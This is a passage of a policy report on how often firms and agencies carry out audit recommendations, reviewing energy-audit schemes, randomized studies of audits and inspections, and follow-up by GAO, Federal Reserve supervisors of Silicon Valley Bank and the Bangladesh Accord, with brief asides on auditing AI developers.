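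However, the auditors may have been too optimistic. Studies of utilities' energy-saving programmes found that actual savings were typically 50% to 80% of those predicted. If the estimates for factories were off by as much, the true average threshold would be between 1.75 and 2.8 years, and the hurdle rate between about 34% and 57%. Those rates are still well above what a bank would charge for a loan, but the lower end is no longer extraordinary for a small firm that could lose its main customer next year.

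Anderson and Newell searched the comments on nearly 40,000 projects for actual results and found very few. Savings were higher than predicted in 121 cases and lower in 83, so there is no clear sign that the predictions were too optimistic. But most of the comments probably concern projects that plants carried out, and plants may have rejected the projects with the least accurate estimates.

Whatever the exact rate, it describes firms that already had the auditor's report. Some energy forecasters had expected information to have a larger effect. In one model of US climate policy, researchers represented information programmes and other policies by lowering industry's hurdle rate to 15%. Firms with detailed advice about their own plants still behaved as if the rate was several times higher. Their rates may have been even higher before the audit, but nobody measured them.

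### What British firms credited to a compulsory audit

The American plants volunteered, so they were probably more interested in saving energy than the average factory. ESOS is mandatory for large organisations. BEIS, then the UK's energy ministry, published the official evaluation, *Research on Energy Audits and Reporting, Including the Energy Savings Opportunity Scheme* (2020). Researchers surveyed 503 organisations by telephone after the first phase, visited ten organisations for case studies (eight of them in ESOS), and interviewed 20 auditors and 13 people from companies that supply energy-saving equipment and services.

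In the survey, 90% of organisations said they had implemented or planned at least one type of energy-saving measure since ESOS began. They credited 38% of these measures at least partly to the scheme. For measures that save transport fuel, the figure was 32%.

The 38% is a share of the measures that firms carried out or planned, whether or not an auditor had recommended them. It is not an implementation rate, because it leaves out the recommendations that firms ignored. Suppose an auditor recommends 25 measures to a firm. The firm carries out ten measures, five of them from the auditor's report, and credits four of the ten partly to ESOS. Its implementation rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%, while the share it credits to the scheme is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The survey has no figure for the implementation rate.

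Attributing a measure "at least partly" to ESOS is also weak evidence that the scheme caused it. Firms attributed only 6% of the measures directly to ESOS, and DESNZ calls the evidence that the scheme led to action that would not have happened without it weak. Firms often gave other reasons for acting, such as replacing worn-out equipment, moving premises or refurbishing a building. ESOS led to less action in organisations that already had energy goals or a certified management system, perhaps because they had already taken the easier measures.

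An audit could still deserve partial credit. In some of the case studies, the audit mainly confirmed measures that staff had already planned, and the organisation valued an outsider's opinion. The American records contain similar comments from plant managers, who used the report to convince senior management that a project would pay. An audit can help in this way even if it tells nobody on site anything new.

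BEIS used the survey to model the energy that ESOS saved. The central estimates add up to about 3.7 TWh (terawatt-hours) a year, compared with the 3.0 TWh the government predicted in 2014. However, the model relied on firms' own reports, and the total depends a lot on how much of the savings one assigns to ESOS from measures only partly credited to it. Only 37% of organisations agreed that changes they made because of ESOS had already produced net savings.

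The Business Energy Advice Service, a voluntary pilot in the West Midlands, provides a more direct figure for smaller firms. Technopolis (2026), the consultancy that evaluated it, reports audits of 2,178 small and medium-sized firms. The standard audits found ways to save about a third of the energy those firms used, with much of the saving coming from solar panels. The technical annex to the *Evaluation of the Business Energy Advice Service (BEAS) pilot* reports what 436 firms said they did next.

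| What the firm did with its recommendations | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Carried out all of them | 12% |
| Carried out some of them | 42% |
| None yet, but had definite plans for some | 7% |
| None, but was still considering some | 24% |
| None, and was not considering any | 15% |

These are shares of firms, so they do not give an implementation rate either. A firm that carried out one recommendation out of ten is in the same row as a firm that carried out nine. But the table shows how rarely firms do everything an auditor suggests, and how many are still undecided when asked. Technopolis warns that unknown response biases may affect answers like these.

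### The barriers that firms and auditors name

Audit2Measure, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, studied what happens between an energy audit and the decision to invest. *Energy efficiency in companies*, by Burgault and Matußek of the German research and consulting organisation adelphi, reports on questionnaires filled in by 31 manufacturers in five countries and 35 energy auditors. IEECP, a European energy policy institute, published the results.

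Companies received more recommendations than they carried out in every area except lighting and building heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The gap was widest for process heat and cooling, which factories use to make their products. Auditors recommended such measures to 13 companies, and only five implemented any. Changing a production process is riskier than changing light bulbs, because a mistake can stop the factory or spoil the product. The sample is far too small for precise comparisons, but the pattern resembles the American one, where plants adopted 44% of steam, heat and cooling projects and 60% of motor projects.

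adelphi combined the project's surveys with a review of the literature to rank the barriers. Economic and organisational barriers came first. The main economic ones were high investment costs and long payback periods. The organisational ones were competing priorities, lack of time and the difficulty of changing routines. Information and competence barriers, such as a lack of expertise or inaccurate recommendations, mattered less, though they were stronger in smaller companies. The project also set out to study behavioural and regulatory barriers, but none of the key challenges that adelphi lists is a regulation.

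The low ranking of information could be partly a result of the audits themselves. A firm that has just received a priced list of measures is unlikely to name lack of information as a barrier, though it might have ranked it first a year earlier. The ranking therefore suggests which barriers remain after an audit, but it is weak evidence about whether audits are worth having.

Organisational barriers are harder to fit into the decision rule than high costs. Lack of time is a hidden cost if the firm could hire someone to do the work, but a staffing constraint if it could not. "Competing priorities" might mean that another project has a better return, or that the person who decides has never looked at the energy report. The surveys give some support to the second reading. Most of the auditors dealt mainly with energy managers or technical staff, but the board made the decision in nearly all the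 large companies and about three quarters of the medium-sized ones. Burgault and Matußek conclude that senior managers are not well enough informed about these measures. BEIS found that UK audits worked better when the auditor presented the results to the people in charge and expressed the savings in terms that a finance department would understand.

Auditors may be part of the problem. According to adelphi, over a third of them do not emphasise benefits other than energy savings and give no guidance on implementation, such as an investment plan. Many companies also criticise the quality of the audits. About half of the 31 companies surveyed said their investment decisions depended partly on the audits, and 11 said they did not. But only 21 had been audited, so some of the 11 may not have had an audit.

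In the surveys, 21 companies said they had saved at least as much on energy as they had planned, including 11 that said they had saved slightly more. This counts against the hidden-cost explanation, which implies that firms that went ahead were often disappointed. However, a company can save what it expected on energy and still have spent far more staff time than the auditor allowed for. Companies also choose the measures they are most sure of, so their good results are weak evidence about the measures they rejected.

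### What stated reasons cannot prove

The American auditors recorded reasons in a standard list from about 1991. For the rest of the 1990s, the records give at least one reason for 12,147 rejected projects, which is 93% of all the rejected projects from those years. The most common answers were:

| Reason | Share of rejected projects |
|---|---|
| Still considering | 27.1% |
| Other | 9.6% |
| Too expensive initially | 7.1% |
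| Lack of staff for analysis or implementation | 6.8% |
| Cash flow prevents implementation | 6.7% |
| Not worthwhile | 5.7% |
| To be implemented later | 5.3% |
| Unsuitable return on investment | 5.1% |

In up to a third of cases, the plant had postponed a decision or an installation rather than rejecting the project for good.

Anderson and Newell sorted the reasons into economic, institutional and financing ones. Economic reasons might explain 93% of the refusals, institutional reasons 82% and financing reasons 58%. The figures overlap because only six of the 22 answers on the list belong to a single category, and those six cover at most about 15% of the rejected projects. "Still considering", for example, fits all three categories. The data therefore don't support the claim that nearly all refusals were sound business decisions, or that most were caused by bureaucracy.

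A more precise list would help only a little. One plant may answer "cash flow prevents implementation" because a bank refused it a loan, and another because it prefers to spend its money on a new product. To tell the two apart, an interviewer would have to see the firm's accounts and the other projects it was considering.

The person who answers may not know the reason, either. The auditors phoned the plant's managers, but a finance director at head office may have rejected the project without explaining why. People also prefer respectable answers, so a manager who never read the report is more likely to say that the project was "impractical" than to admit this. The American list had no code for an unread report.

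Records of what plants chose have an advantage over surveys because they do not depend on anyone's explanation. Both suggest that many small manufacturers want their money back within about two years. But the economists inferred the firms' hurdle rates, the minimum returns they require, from the auditors' estimates, so if the auditors overestimated savings, firms would seem more impatient than they were. The economists could not explain why such short limits are so common. They think most of the rejected projects may have been economically undesirable once risks and unmeasured costs are included, though they could not rule out bureaucratic obstacles for many of them.

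For the same reason, researchers cannot tell from the records how large the implementation shortfall is. If half of the refusals were sensible, about 23% of all recommendations were justified but left undone. If a tenth were sensible, the figure is about 42%. Researchers can estimate the shortfall better by changing one thing, such as a subsidy or the information a firm receives, and comparing firms that got the change with similar firms that did not.

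### Action plans and published implementation rates

In 2023, before this question was settled, the EU revised its directive, and the new Article 11 bases the duty on energy use instead of company size. According to adelphi, a company that uses more than 10 terajoules a year (about 2.8 gigawatt-hours), averaged over three years, must have an audit every four years. A company that uses more than 85 terajoules must run an energy management system. Companies must also draw up action plans based on the audit's recommendations and publish the plans and their implementation rates every year.

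Publication puts a firm's reputation at stake and may also make managers read the report. The effect will depend on what national laws require a plan to contain, so adelphi wants minimum standards. There are no results yet. The new audit duty is due to apply from 11 October 2026, but *Mamma M-ESOS*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, says that some member states have not passed the necessary laws in time.

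According to adelphi, four member states have gone further and required large energy users to carry out some of the measures. They include Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, though Germany's requirement was a response to the energy crisis and lasted only until 2024. Firms cannot refuse bad advice under such a requirement, so the quality of the auditor's estimates matters much more.

The UK also considered making audit recommendations mandatory and asked for views on this in its 2021 consultation on ESOS, as Barlow notes in *UK Government publishes ESOS Phase 3 consultation response*. The government chose to require disclosure instead. Under regulations from 2023, a firm must file an action plan listing the measures it will take and when, and then report on its progress, though it may also file a statement that it will take no measures. A board-level director has to approve the plan, according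 to the law firm Linklaters, and the Environment Agency publishes it.

According to DESNZ's early results for this third phase, 7,145 corporate groups had confirmed by February 2025 that ESOS applied to them, and 5,403 had filed an action plan. About two thirds of the 7,145 groups (4,716) had promised at least one energy-saving action in their plans. These figures were provisional because more plans were still arriving.

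The audits had identified possible savings of 47 TWh a year, about 5% of the energy that participants reported using. The department calculated that firms would need to achieve about 15% of those savings for ESOS to match the reduction the government had forecast in 2014, and it called this feasible. That share is much lower than the 45% of recommended savings that American plants achieved voluntarily.

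*ESOS progress update deadline looms* (Edney, 2025), written for the energy consultancy Verco, gives a first indication of what firms plan. Firms expected to save 4,032 GWh in 2024 and 2025, which was 62% of the savings they planned for 2024 to 2027, so the four-year total is about 6.5 TWh. That looks small beside 47 TWh a year, but firms did not have to list every measure they intended to take, so dividing one number by the other would not give a reliable rate.

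The first data on whether firms kept their promises came out in August 2026. The Environment Agency's *ESOS Newsletter* (2026) describes a dataset that shows whether firms have implemented each measure in their plans, and whether they did so by the date they had given. The newsletter reports that over 86% of participants now comply with the duties to file a notification, a plan and a progress update. It gives no implementation rate, although anyone could calculate one from the dataset.

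That rate would cover only the measures that firms chose to put in their plans. If an audit recommends 20 measures and a firm plans four and carries out three, its rate is 75%, although it has followed only 15% of the advice. A firm that plans very little can easily reach 100%. Some of the planned measures may also have come from sources other than the audit, and the firms report on their own work.

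Regulations that came into force on 22 July 2026 bring ESOS closer to an implement-or-explain duty. Firms in the fourth phase must explain which measures in their previous action plan they did not carry out, and why. They must also estimate the energy savings from each measure separately instead of giving one total. The duty to explain covers only measures in the plan, so firms do not have to justify leaving a recommendation out. According to Energy Advice Hub's *Government publishes ESOS Phase 4 changes* (2026), the government will keep the reasons firms give confidential because they may be commercially sensitive.

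If its answers are confidential, a firm might admit to a regulator that it ran out of money, which it is unlikely to say publicly. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from judging whether a firm's reasons for not implementing a recommendation are good.

So far, the fines have been for missing paperwork. Travers Smith counted more than 160 civil penalties between November 2025 and August 2026 for failing to comply with the third phase. They averaged just over £20,000, and the highest was £67,500. Fines of this size may persuade a company to file on time, especially as the Environment Agency publishes the names. But they do not raise the expected penalty for leaving a measure undone, because a company can lawfully file a plan with no actions in it. Companies' first explanations for not carrying out their plans are due with the fourth-phase notifications, by 5 December 2027, and DESNZ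 intends to use them when it writes later rules.

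## Experiments and natural experiments on audits and inspections

Records of energy audits show what firms did afterwards, but not what they would have done without an audit. To measure the audit's effect, researchers need a group of unaudited firms that otherwise differs from the audited ones only by chance. They can run an experiment, choosing at random which firms to audit, or use a *natural experiment*, in which a government already made a more or less random choice for its own reasons.

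Even randomly chosen groups differ a little, so every estimate of an audit's effect has a margin of error. Researchers often report it as a *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance alone. The true effect is probably within about two standard errors of the estimate. If that range includes zero, the audit may have had no effect.

### A compulsory audit with no duty to follow the advice

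New York City's Local Law 87 comes close to testing the effect of information alone. Since 2013, owners of buildings larger than 50,000 square feet have had to commission an energy audit every ten years and send the city the results, including recommended measures, which they are free to ignore. The last digit of a building's tax number determines the year of its audit, so the owners who went first were not simply the most eager.

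Researchers at New York University compared buildings audited in 2013 or 2014 with buildings that were not, using a sample of 3,563 blocks of flats and 418 office buildings. They measured how much each building's energy use per square foot changed between 2011–12 and 2015–16, allowing for differences in age, size and fuel.

| | Blocks of flats | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated energy saving from the audit | 2.5% | 4.9% |
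| Range that holds the true figure with 95% probability | 0.4% to 4.5% | −0.8% to 10.5% |
| Expected saving from recommended measures that pay back within two years | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Expected saving from the compulsory tune-up | about 2% | about 2% |
| Yearly saving on energy bills per square foot | 3.8 cents | 12.1 cents |

The energy savings from the audits are small. For offices they may be zero, though the researchers estimate about a 96% chance that audits lowered energy use.

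The law does require owners to tune up their existing systems at the time of the audit, for example by cleaning light fittings and making sure that water pumps run as designed. If owners did this, the tune-up accounts for most of the 2.5% saved in flats, and the recommendations added only about half a percentage point, although the cheap measures alone should have saved 4.6%. In offices, the recommendations may have added about three points. These estimates of what the recommendations added are rough, because the ranges are wide and the researchers did not know which measures each owner had carried out.

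An audit costs about 15 cents per square foot. The owner of an average office building recovers that cost in a little over a year, and the owner of an average block of flats in about four years, not counting the cost of any measures.

One possible explanation is that owners needed more time, since they are unlikely to replace a boiler that has ten good years left. When the researchers repeated the comparison with only the buildings audited in 2013, which had had an extra year to act, they found no larger effect, though some expensive work could still have come after 2016. They also suggested that the audits may have been poor, that owners may have earned more by renovating a lobby, and that a compulsory scheme reaches owners who have no interest in saving energy. The last point would help explain why the American factories, which had volunteered for their audits, did much better.

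The comparison is imperfect because the audited offices were worth more per square foot than the others. All the buildings already had to disclose their energy use under an earlier law, so the result is only the effect of adding audits to disclosure. Owners still awaiting an audit knew it was coming, and if some of them acted early, the audits would look less effective than they were. In 2019 the city went further and limited large buildings' fossil-fuel energy use, with fines for exceeding the limit.

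### Feedback to doctors

Health researchers have run hundreds of trials of a milder kind of audit. Someone measures how often a doctor follows recommended practice, in prescribing for example, and tells the doctor the result, usually with no penalty. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 of these studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research.

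In the 177 studies that the reviewers could combine, feedback raised the share of cases in which staff followed the recommended practice by a median of 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the outcomes did not improve or got worse, and a quarter improved by 8.6 points or more. The reviewers' weighted average, which gave larger studies more weight, was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If doctors treat 60% of their patients as a guideline recommends, a 6.2-point gain would raise that share to about 66%.

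These trials don't isolate the effect of information either. In *Audit and feedback*, 56% of the groups that received feedback or a similar intervention also received training, and 15% received reminders. The reviewers judged 39% of the studies to have a high risk of bias. Four fifths of the studies dealt with physicians, who have professional reasons to follow a guideline. A factory owner doesn't have those reasons to follow an energy auditor's advice, so the average effect for companies could well be lower.

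The reviewers examined why some feedback works much better than the rest. According to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *How to use audit and feedback to improve patient care* (2025), feedback works better when people get their own figures instead of a team average, when there is a lot of room for improvement, and when respected colleagues take part. The 2012 edition of the review also linked larger effects to explicit targets and an action plan.

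Most of this evidence comes from comparing trials that had a feature with trials that lacked it, and *Audit and feedback* describes its own comparisons as exploratory. Hospitals that write action plans, for example, may be better run in other ways. Still, the findings suggest an easy way to improve safety audits. A recommendation to "the company" is like feedback to a whole team, and a named manager with a number to reach may be more likely to act on it. At the invented developer where 140 accounts could copy the model weights, the auditor could list each manager's accounts separately.

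### When the advice is wrong

Owners who ignore an audit's advice may be right to do so. The economists Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram tested such advice in a Michigan trial of the federal Weatherization Assistance Program, published in 2018. The program pays for measures such as insulation and new furnaces in low-income homes. An auditor visits each home and uses an engineering model to choose measures expected to save more than they cost. The household pays nothing, so neither a lack of money nor a requirement for high returns should lead it to refuse.

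The economists randomly selected some households from a group of about 30,000 for intensive help with applying. They compared energy use in the two groups to estimate how the measures affected households that joined because of the help. This estimate is imprecise because few households took up the offer, so the economists also compared households that had applied to the programme, without random assignment.

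The measures saved less than a third of the energy that the engineering model had predicted. The upfront cost was about twice the value of the energy saved. The economists found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, which is evidence against the common explanation that people turn up the heating once it becomes cheaper. Even with the benefits of lower emissions included, the investment lost about 7.8% a year.

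An error of that size would reverse many of the calculations in an audit report. The hypothetical $100,000 measure in the section on theory was supposed to save $40,000 a year for ten years. If it saved only a third of that, its net value at a hurdle rate of 10% would fall from $146,000 to about −$18,000, and a firm would be right to refuse it.

The Michigan figure can't be generalised to every audit. It comes from one programme for low-income homes, where the condition of the building and the household's habits can make predictions inaccurate. The American factory records gave no clear sign that the auditors had been too optimistic. But the trial shows why someone has to measure the results after people follow an audit's advice.

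### Auditors whom the plant does not choose or pay

Auditors can also misreport deliberately. In 1996, the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat set up a scheme that requires plants with high pollution potential to have an annual audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution, recommends ways to control it, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had apparently reported readings they never took.

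Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants in two industrial regions. They drew lots to put about half of the plants under new rules:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
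- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how close their readings were to the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of those plants without telling the auditors in advance, so the economists could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

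Under the old system, many reports were false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, the small particles and droplets in smoke. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% above the limit. A reading just below the limit attracts little attention, and an auditor can invent one without hiring a laboratory.

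The reform made the auditors much more honest, and the plants then polluted less.

| Outcome | Effect of the reform | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 23 percentage points fewer, down from 29 | 3.9 |
| Pollution, all pollutants | 0.21 standard deviations lower | 0.10 |
| Water pollution | 0.30 standard deviations lower | 0.16 |
| Air pollution | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.06 |
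| Readings that really were within the limit | 2.7 percentage points more, up from 57 | 2.7 |

A *standard deviation* measures how widely readings vary, so the economists could use it to combine pollutants with different units. For one measure of organic waste in water, a fifth of a standard deviation was about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30. The average reduction in pollution was therefore large but uncertain, with a 95% range for all pollutants from almost nothing to about 0.4 standard deviations.

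Part of the estimate also comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were also high.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties explain why. The regulator sent a closure warning or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases when its inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% when they found one above ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore raised the expected penalty sharply for the worst polluters and very little for the rest.

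The sample was too small to test each of the four changes separately, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09) when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the economists did not assign its timing at random. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting better auditors.

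Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because without back-checks an auditor could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. Back-checks alone would also have been weak, since a plant could still have rehired an auditor known for leniency. The researchers tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

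Under both systems, between a quarter and just over a third of plants filed no audit report in a given year, even though they risked losing their water and electricity. The economists surveyed emissions at all the plants, in case the worst polluters were the ones that didn't file. They did not track the auditors' recommendations, so the experiment shows that honest findings reduced pollution but not whether plants followed the advice. It also lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the back-checks could have started colluding with auditors later.

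According to the International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines in January 2015 based on these findings. The guidelines include random assignment, fixed or centrally paid fees, and random checks of auditors' reports.

Copying the reform for AI developers would be harder. An engineer can measure the smoke from the same chimney ten days later, but two honest auditors could disagree on whether a developer "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. Back-checks would suit the parts of an audit that a second team can repeat, such as counting the accounts that can copy the model weights or rerunning a capability test. Random assignment also takes more work when an auditor needs months to learn how a client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

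### Twice as many inspections, the same penalties

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to plants, but it has too few to visit as often as the rules require. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that ran at the same time as the audit trial. The experiment roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and left the penalties for pollution unchanged.

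Pollution fell only slightly. The economists' summary, *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* (Microeconomic Insights), explains that the plants that responded were mainly those that would have been just above the limit, and they moved to just below it.

The regulator had required the plants to install pollution controls, and most had done so. The equipment reduced pollution sharply when plants ran it, but the extra inspections persuaded few of them to run it more. This resembles the compliance on paper that Meyer and Rowan described, except that the plants had installed equipment. An auditor who recommended a filter and later checked only that the plant had bought one would have recorded a high implementation rate.

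The likely reason is that the regulator punished only extreme pollution and already knew where to look for it. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra inspections found many more plants above the limit or twice the limit, but no more above five or ten times the limit. In the decision rule, the yearly chance of a fine is the chance that an inspector finds the problem multiplied by the chance that the regulator then imposes a fine. If the chance of a fine after detection is close to zero, doubling the chance of detection barely raises the yearly chance of a fine.

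The economists compare this to a police force that impounds the cars of a few extreme speeders and lets everyone else go. They would prefer smaller, predictable penalties, such as a tax on each unit of pollution. They also modeled how plants decide whether to control pollution, and used the model to compare ways of choosing which plants to inspect. In the model, inspecting plants that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

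That last result depends on the model's assumptions, while the experiment directly measured the weak effect of the extra inspections. But even the regulator's own information was poor, because it had to judge a year of pollution from a few spot checks of about half an hour each. An annual audit of an AI developer could have the same weakness if the auditor sees only a few weeks of the year's work.

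### Random safety inspections in California

Safety inspections reduced worker injuries in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared changes over time in injuries and other outcomes at 409 workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection and 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

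In testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison firms and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. He and his colleagues found no sign that inspections harmed employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. Because injuries are fairly rare at any one workplace, 409 pairs is a modest sample, and the true reduction could be well below or above 9%. A sample of this size could also miss a small loss of jobs.

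California's safety inspectors can fine an employer for a hazard and order its removal. In the Gujarat experiment, the average plant had little to fear from an inspector who found it somewhat over the limit. This is probably the main reason the results differed, though the settings also differ in wealth, industry and the kind of harm.

The Californian study cannot separate the effect of the fine from the effects of the order to fix the hazard, the inspector's advice, or the shock of the visit. It compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so it does not show what a second or third inspection would add.

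### What each design isolates

None of these researchers varied the penalty for leaving a recommendation undone, which is the change that would matter most for an implement-or-explain duty. Evidence on the effect of penalties has to come from cases such as the Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement for garment factories. The effects in the table are in different units, so they cannot be compared directly to find which approach works best.

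| Study | What differed between the groups | What it isolates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York buildings | A compulsory audit and tune-up, with no duty to follow the advice | Information, plus a small compulsory measure | 2.5% less energy in flats, perhaps 4.9% less in offices |
| Feedback to doctors | Figures on their own practice, often with training | Information, though rarely alone | Recommended practice up by 6.2 percentage points on average |
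| Michigan homes | Help with applying for free measures | Whether the advice was right | Less than a third of the predicted savings |
| Gujarat audits | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor | Honest auditing, where the regulator already punished extreme pollution | False reports of compliance down by about 80%, pollution down by 0.21 standard deviations |
| Gujarat inspections | About twice as many inspections | More inspection, with penalties unchanged | Pollution down slightly |
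| Californian workplaces | A random inspection by officials who can impose fines | Inspection and a real penalty together | 9% fewer injuries |

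## Follow-up on findings in government, banking and garment factories

Follow-up systems differ greatly in what happens to an organisation that ignores a finding. GAO, the US federal auditor, can remind an agency of a finding and tell the public that the agency has not acted. American bank examiners can order a bank to act. Under the Bangladesh Accord, an agreement between clothing brands and trade unions, brands had to stop buying from garment factories that refused to make repairs.

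### Public reminders from GAO

Follow-up starts with the agency's reply, which GAO summarises in its report. In GAO's *Government Performance Management*, for example, four agencies agreed with the recommendations and described what they planned to do. The Office of Management and Budget, which also received a recommendation, did not comment.

GAO then lists each recommendation in a public database and usually checks with the agency at least once a year, looking for documents that show what the agency has changed. In fiscal 2025 it sent 31 letters about priority recommendations to the heads of departments and agencies and, for the first time, also wrote to the chief financial and information officers of some agencies. These letters are the strongest measure GAO can take on its own.

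GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* gives the latest implementation rate as 77% after five years, three points below GAO's target. The older four-year rate was between 75% and 77% from 2020 to 2023 and fell to 70% in 2024. Because the two rates cover different lengths of time, the rise from 70% to 77% does not by itself show that agencies are acting faster.

GAO attributes the delays to the growing complexity of government problems, which often involve several agencies. The agencies might give other reasons, such as a lack of money or disagreement with the advice. GAO says it now meets with officials to find out what is causing the delays.

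Priority letters don't always work. According to Legis1 (2026), a news service on Congress, NASA made no progress in a year on four priority recommendations covering matters such as cybersecurity and the cost of its Artemis Moon programme. Congress also had 277 GAO recommendations still open in February 2026, according to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026). Members had introduced bills that would fully or partly address 103 of them.

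Still, 77% is a high rate for an auditor that cannot compel agencies to act, and well above the 53% of energy projects that American factories adopted after free advice. One reason may be that agencies spend public money and do not need a quick return. Another is that agencies depend on Congress for their budgets, and Congress requests or requires nearly all of GAO's work, so an agency that ignores GAO risks annoying the people who fund it.

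### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, has much stronger powers. Its examiners send banks findings graded as "matters requiring attention" or "matters requiring immediate attention", and close a finding only after checking that the bank has corrected the problem. If the bank is slow, they can lower its rating. A rating of "deficient" creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank agrees to specific corrections. The Federal Reserve can then issue binding orders and impose fines.

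Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of the bank seven weeks later. In the covering letter, Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, put most of the blame on the managers and board, but also wrote that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action".

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, not counting four on consumer protection. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported that other banks had around ten. The Federal Reserve lists the date of each finding, so readers can work out how old each one was.

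| Age when the bank failed | Findings | Of which "immediate" | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two years | 7 | 3 | Computer systems, data, suppliers |
| One to two years | 8 | 2 | Cash needs, lending |
| Less than one year | 16 | 7 | Board, risk management, internal audit, access to computer systems |
| All | 31 | 12 | |

The oldest finding dated from June 2019, and five of the twelve "immediate" ones had been open for more than a year. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to the bank since 2019. If that total covers the same kinds of finding as the 31 open ones, the bank had closed 23, or 43%. This rate isn't comparable with GAO's 77%, because over half of the open findings were less than a year old.

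Closing the oldest findings would probably not have saved the bank. It failed because it mismanaged the risks of rising interest rates and deposit withdrawals. Only seven of the 31 findings dealt directly with those risks, and the one on interest rates came in November 2022, less than four months before the failure. Examiners found some of the important problems late, which a higher implementation rate would not have corrected.

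Supervisors were also slow to escalate. In late 2021, after an examination that led to six findings on how the bank managed its cash needs, they considered rating its governance "deficient". They decided they lacked the evidence, because a different team had rated the bank "satisfactory" only a few months earlier. In May 2022 they issued three "immediate" findings on the board, risk management and internal audit, and in August they lowered the rating. The resulting memorandum of understanding was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

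The review gives several reasons for this:

- The bank grew past $100 billion in assets in 2021 and moved to a different group of supervisors. Nobody had planned the handover, and the new team needed time to learn about the bank.
- Staff felt pressure from policymakers to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum on information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. All seven of the oldest findings were about technology, data and suppliers.
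- Banking assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022, while the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3%.
- Several offices had to agree on the 2022 memorandum, and they also considered waiting for the results of further examinations.

The Federal Reserve was reviewing itself, and part of its review criticises policy that Barr inherited, because the pressure on staff had begun before he took office in 2022. The Federal Reserve admits that the effect of those policy changes on Silicon Valley Bank is difficult to judge. Its independent inspector general agreed that supervision had not kept up. The inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach for regional banks did not change with the bank's risks, and recommended that the Federal Reserve reassess it.

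In its internal checks, the Federal Reserve's Board in Washington had rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large and regional banks "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

Silicon Valley Bank faced a potentially very large penalty for leaving a finding open, but the chance that supervisors would impose it soon was small. The polluting plants in Gujarat faced similar odds unless they were extremely dirty. Silicon Valley Bank is a single case, studied because it failed, so its record can show how escalation breaks down but not how often banks in general fix the problems supervisors find.

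### How the Bangladesh Accord followed up

The Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, which housed garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed at least 1,138 people. Clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract that covered more than 1,600 factories by 2017. The Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017) describes its procedure.

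1. Engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards. They sent their reports to the owner, the brands that bought from the factory, and workers' representatives.
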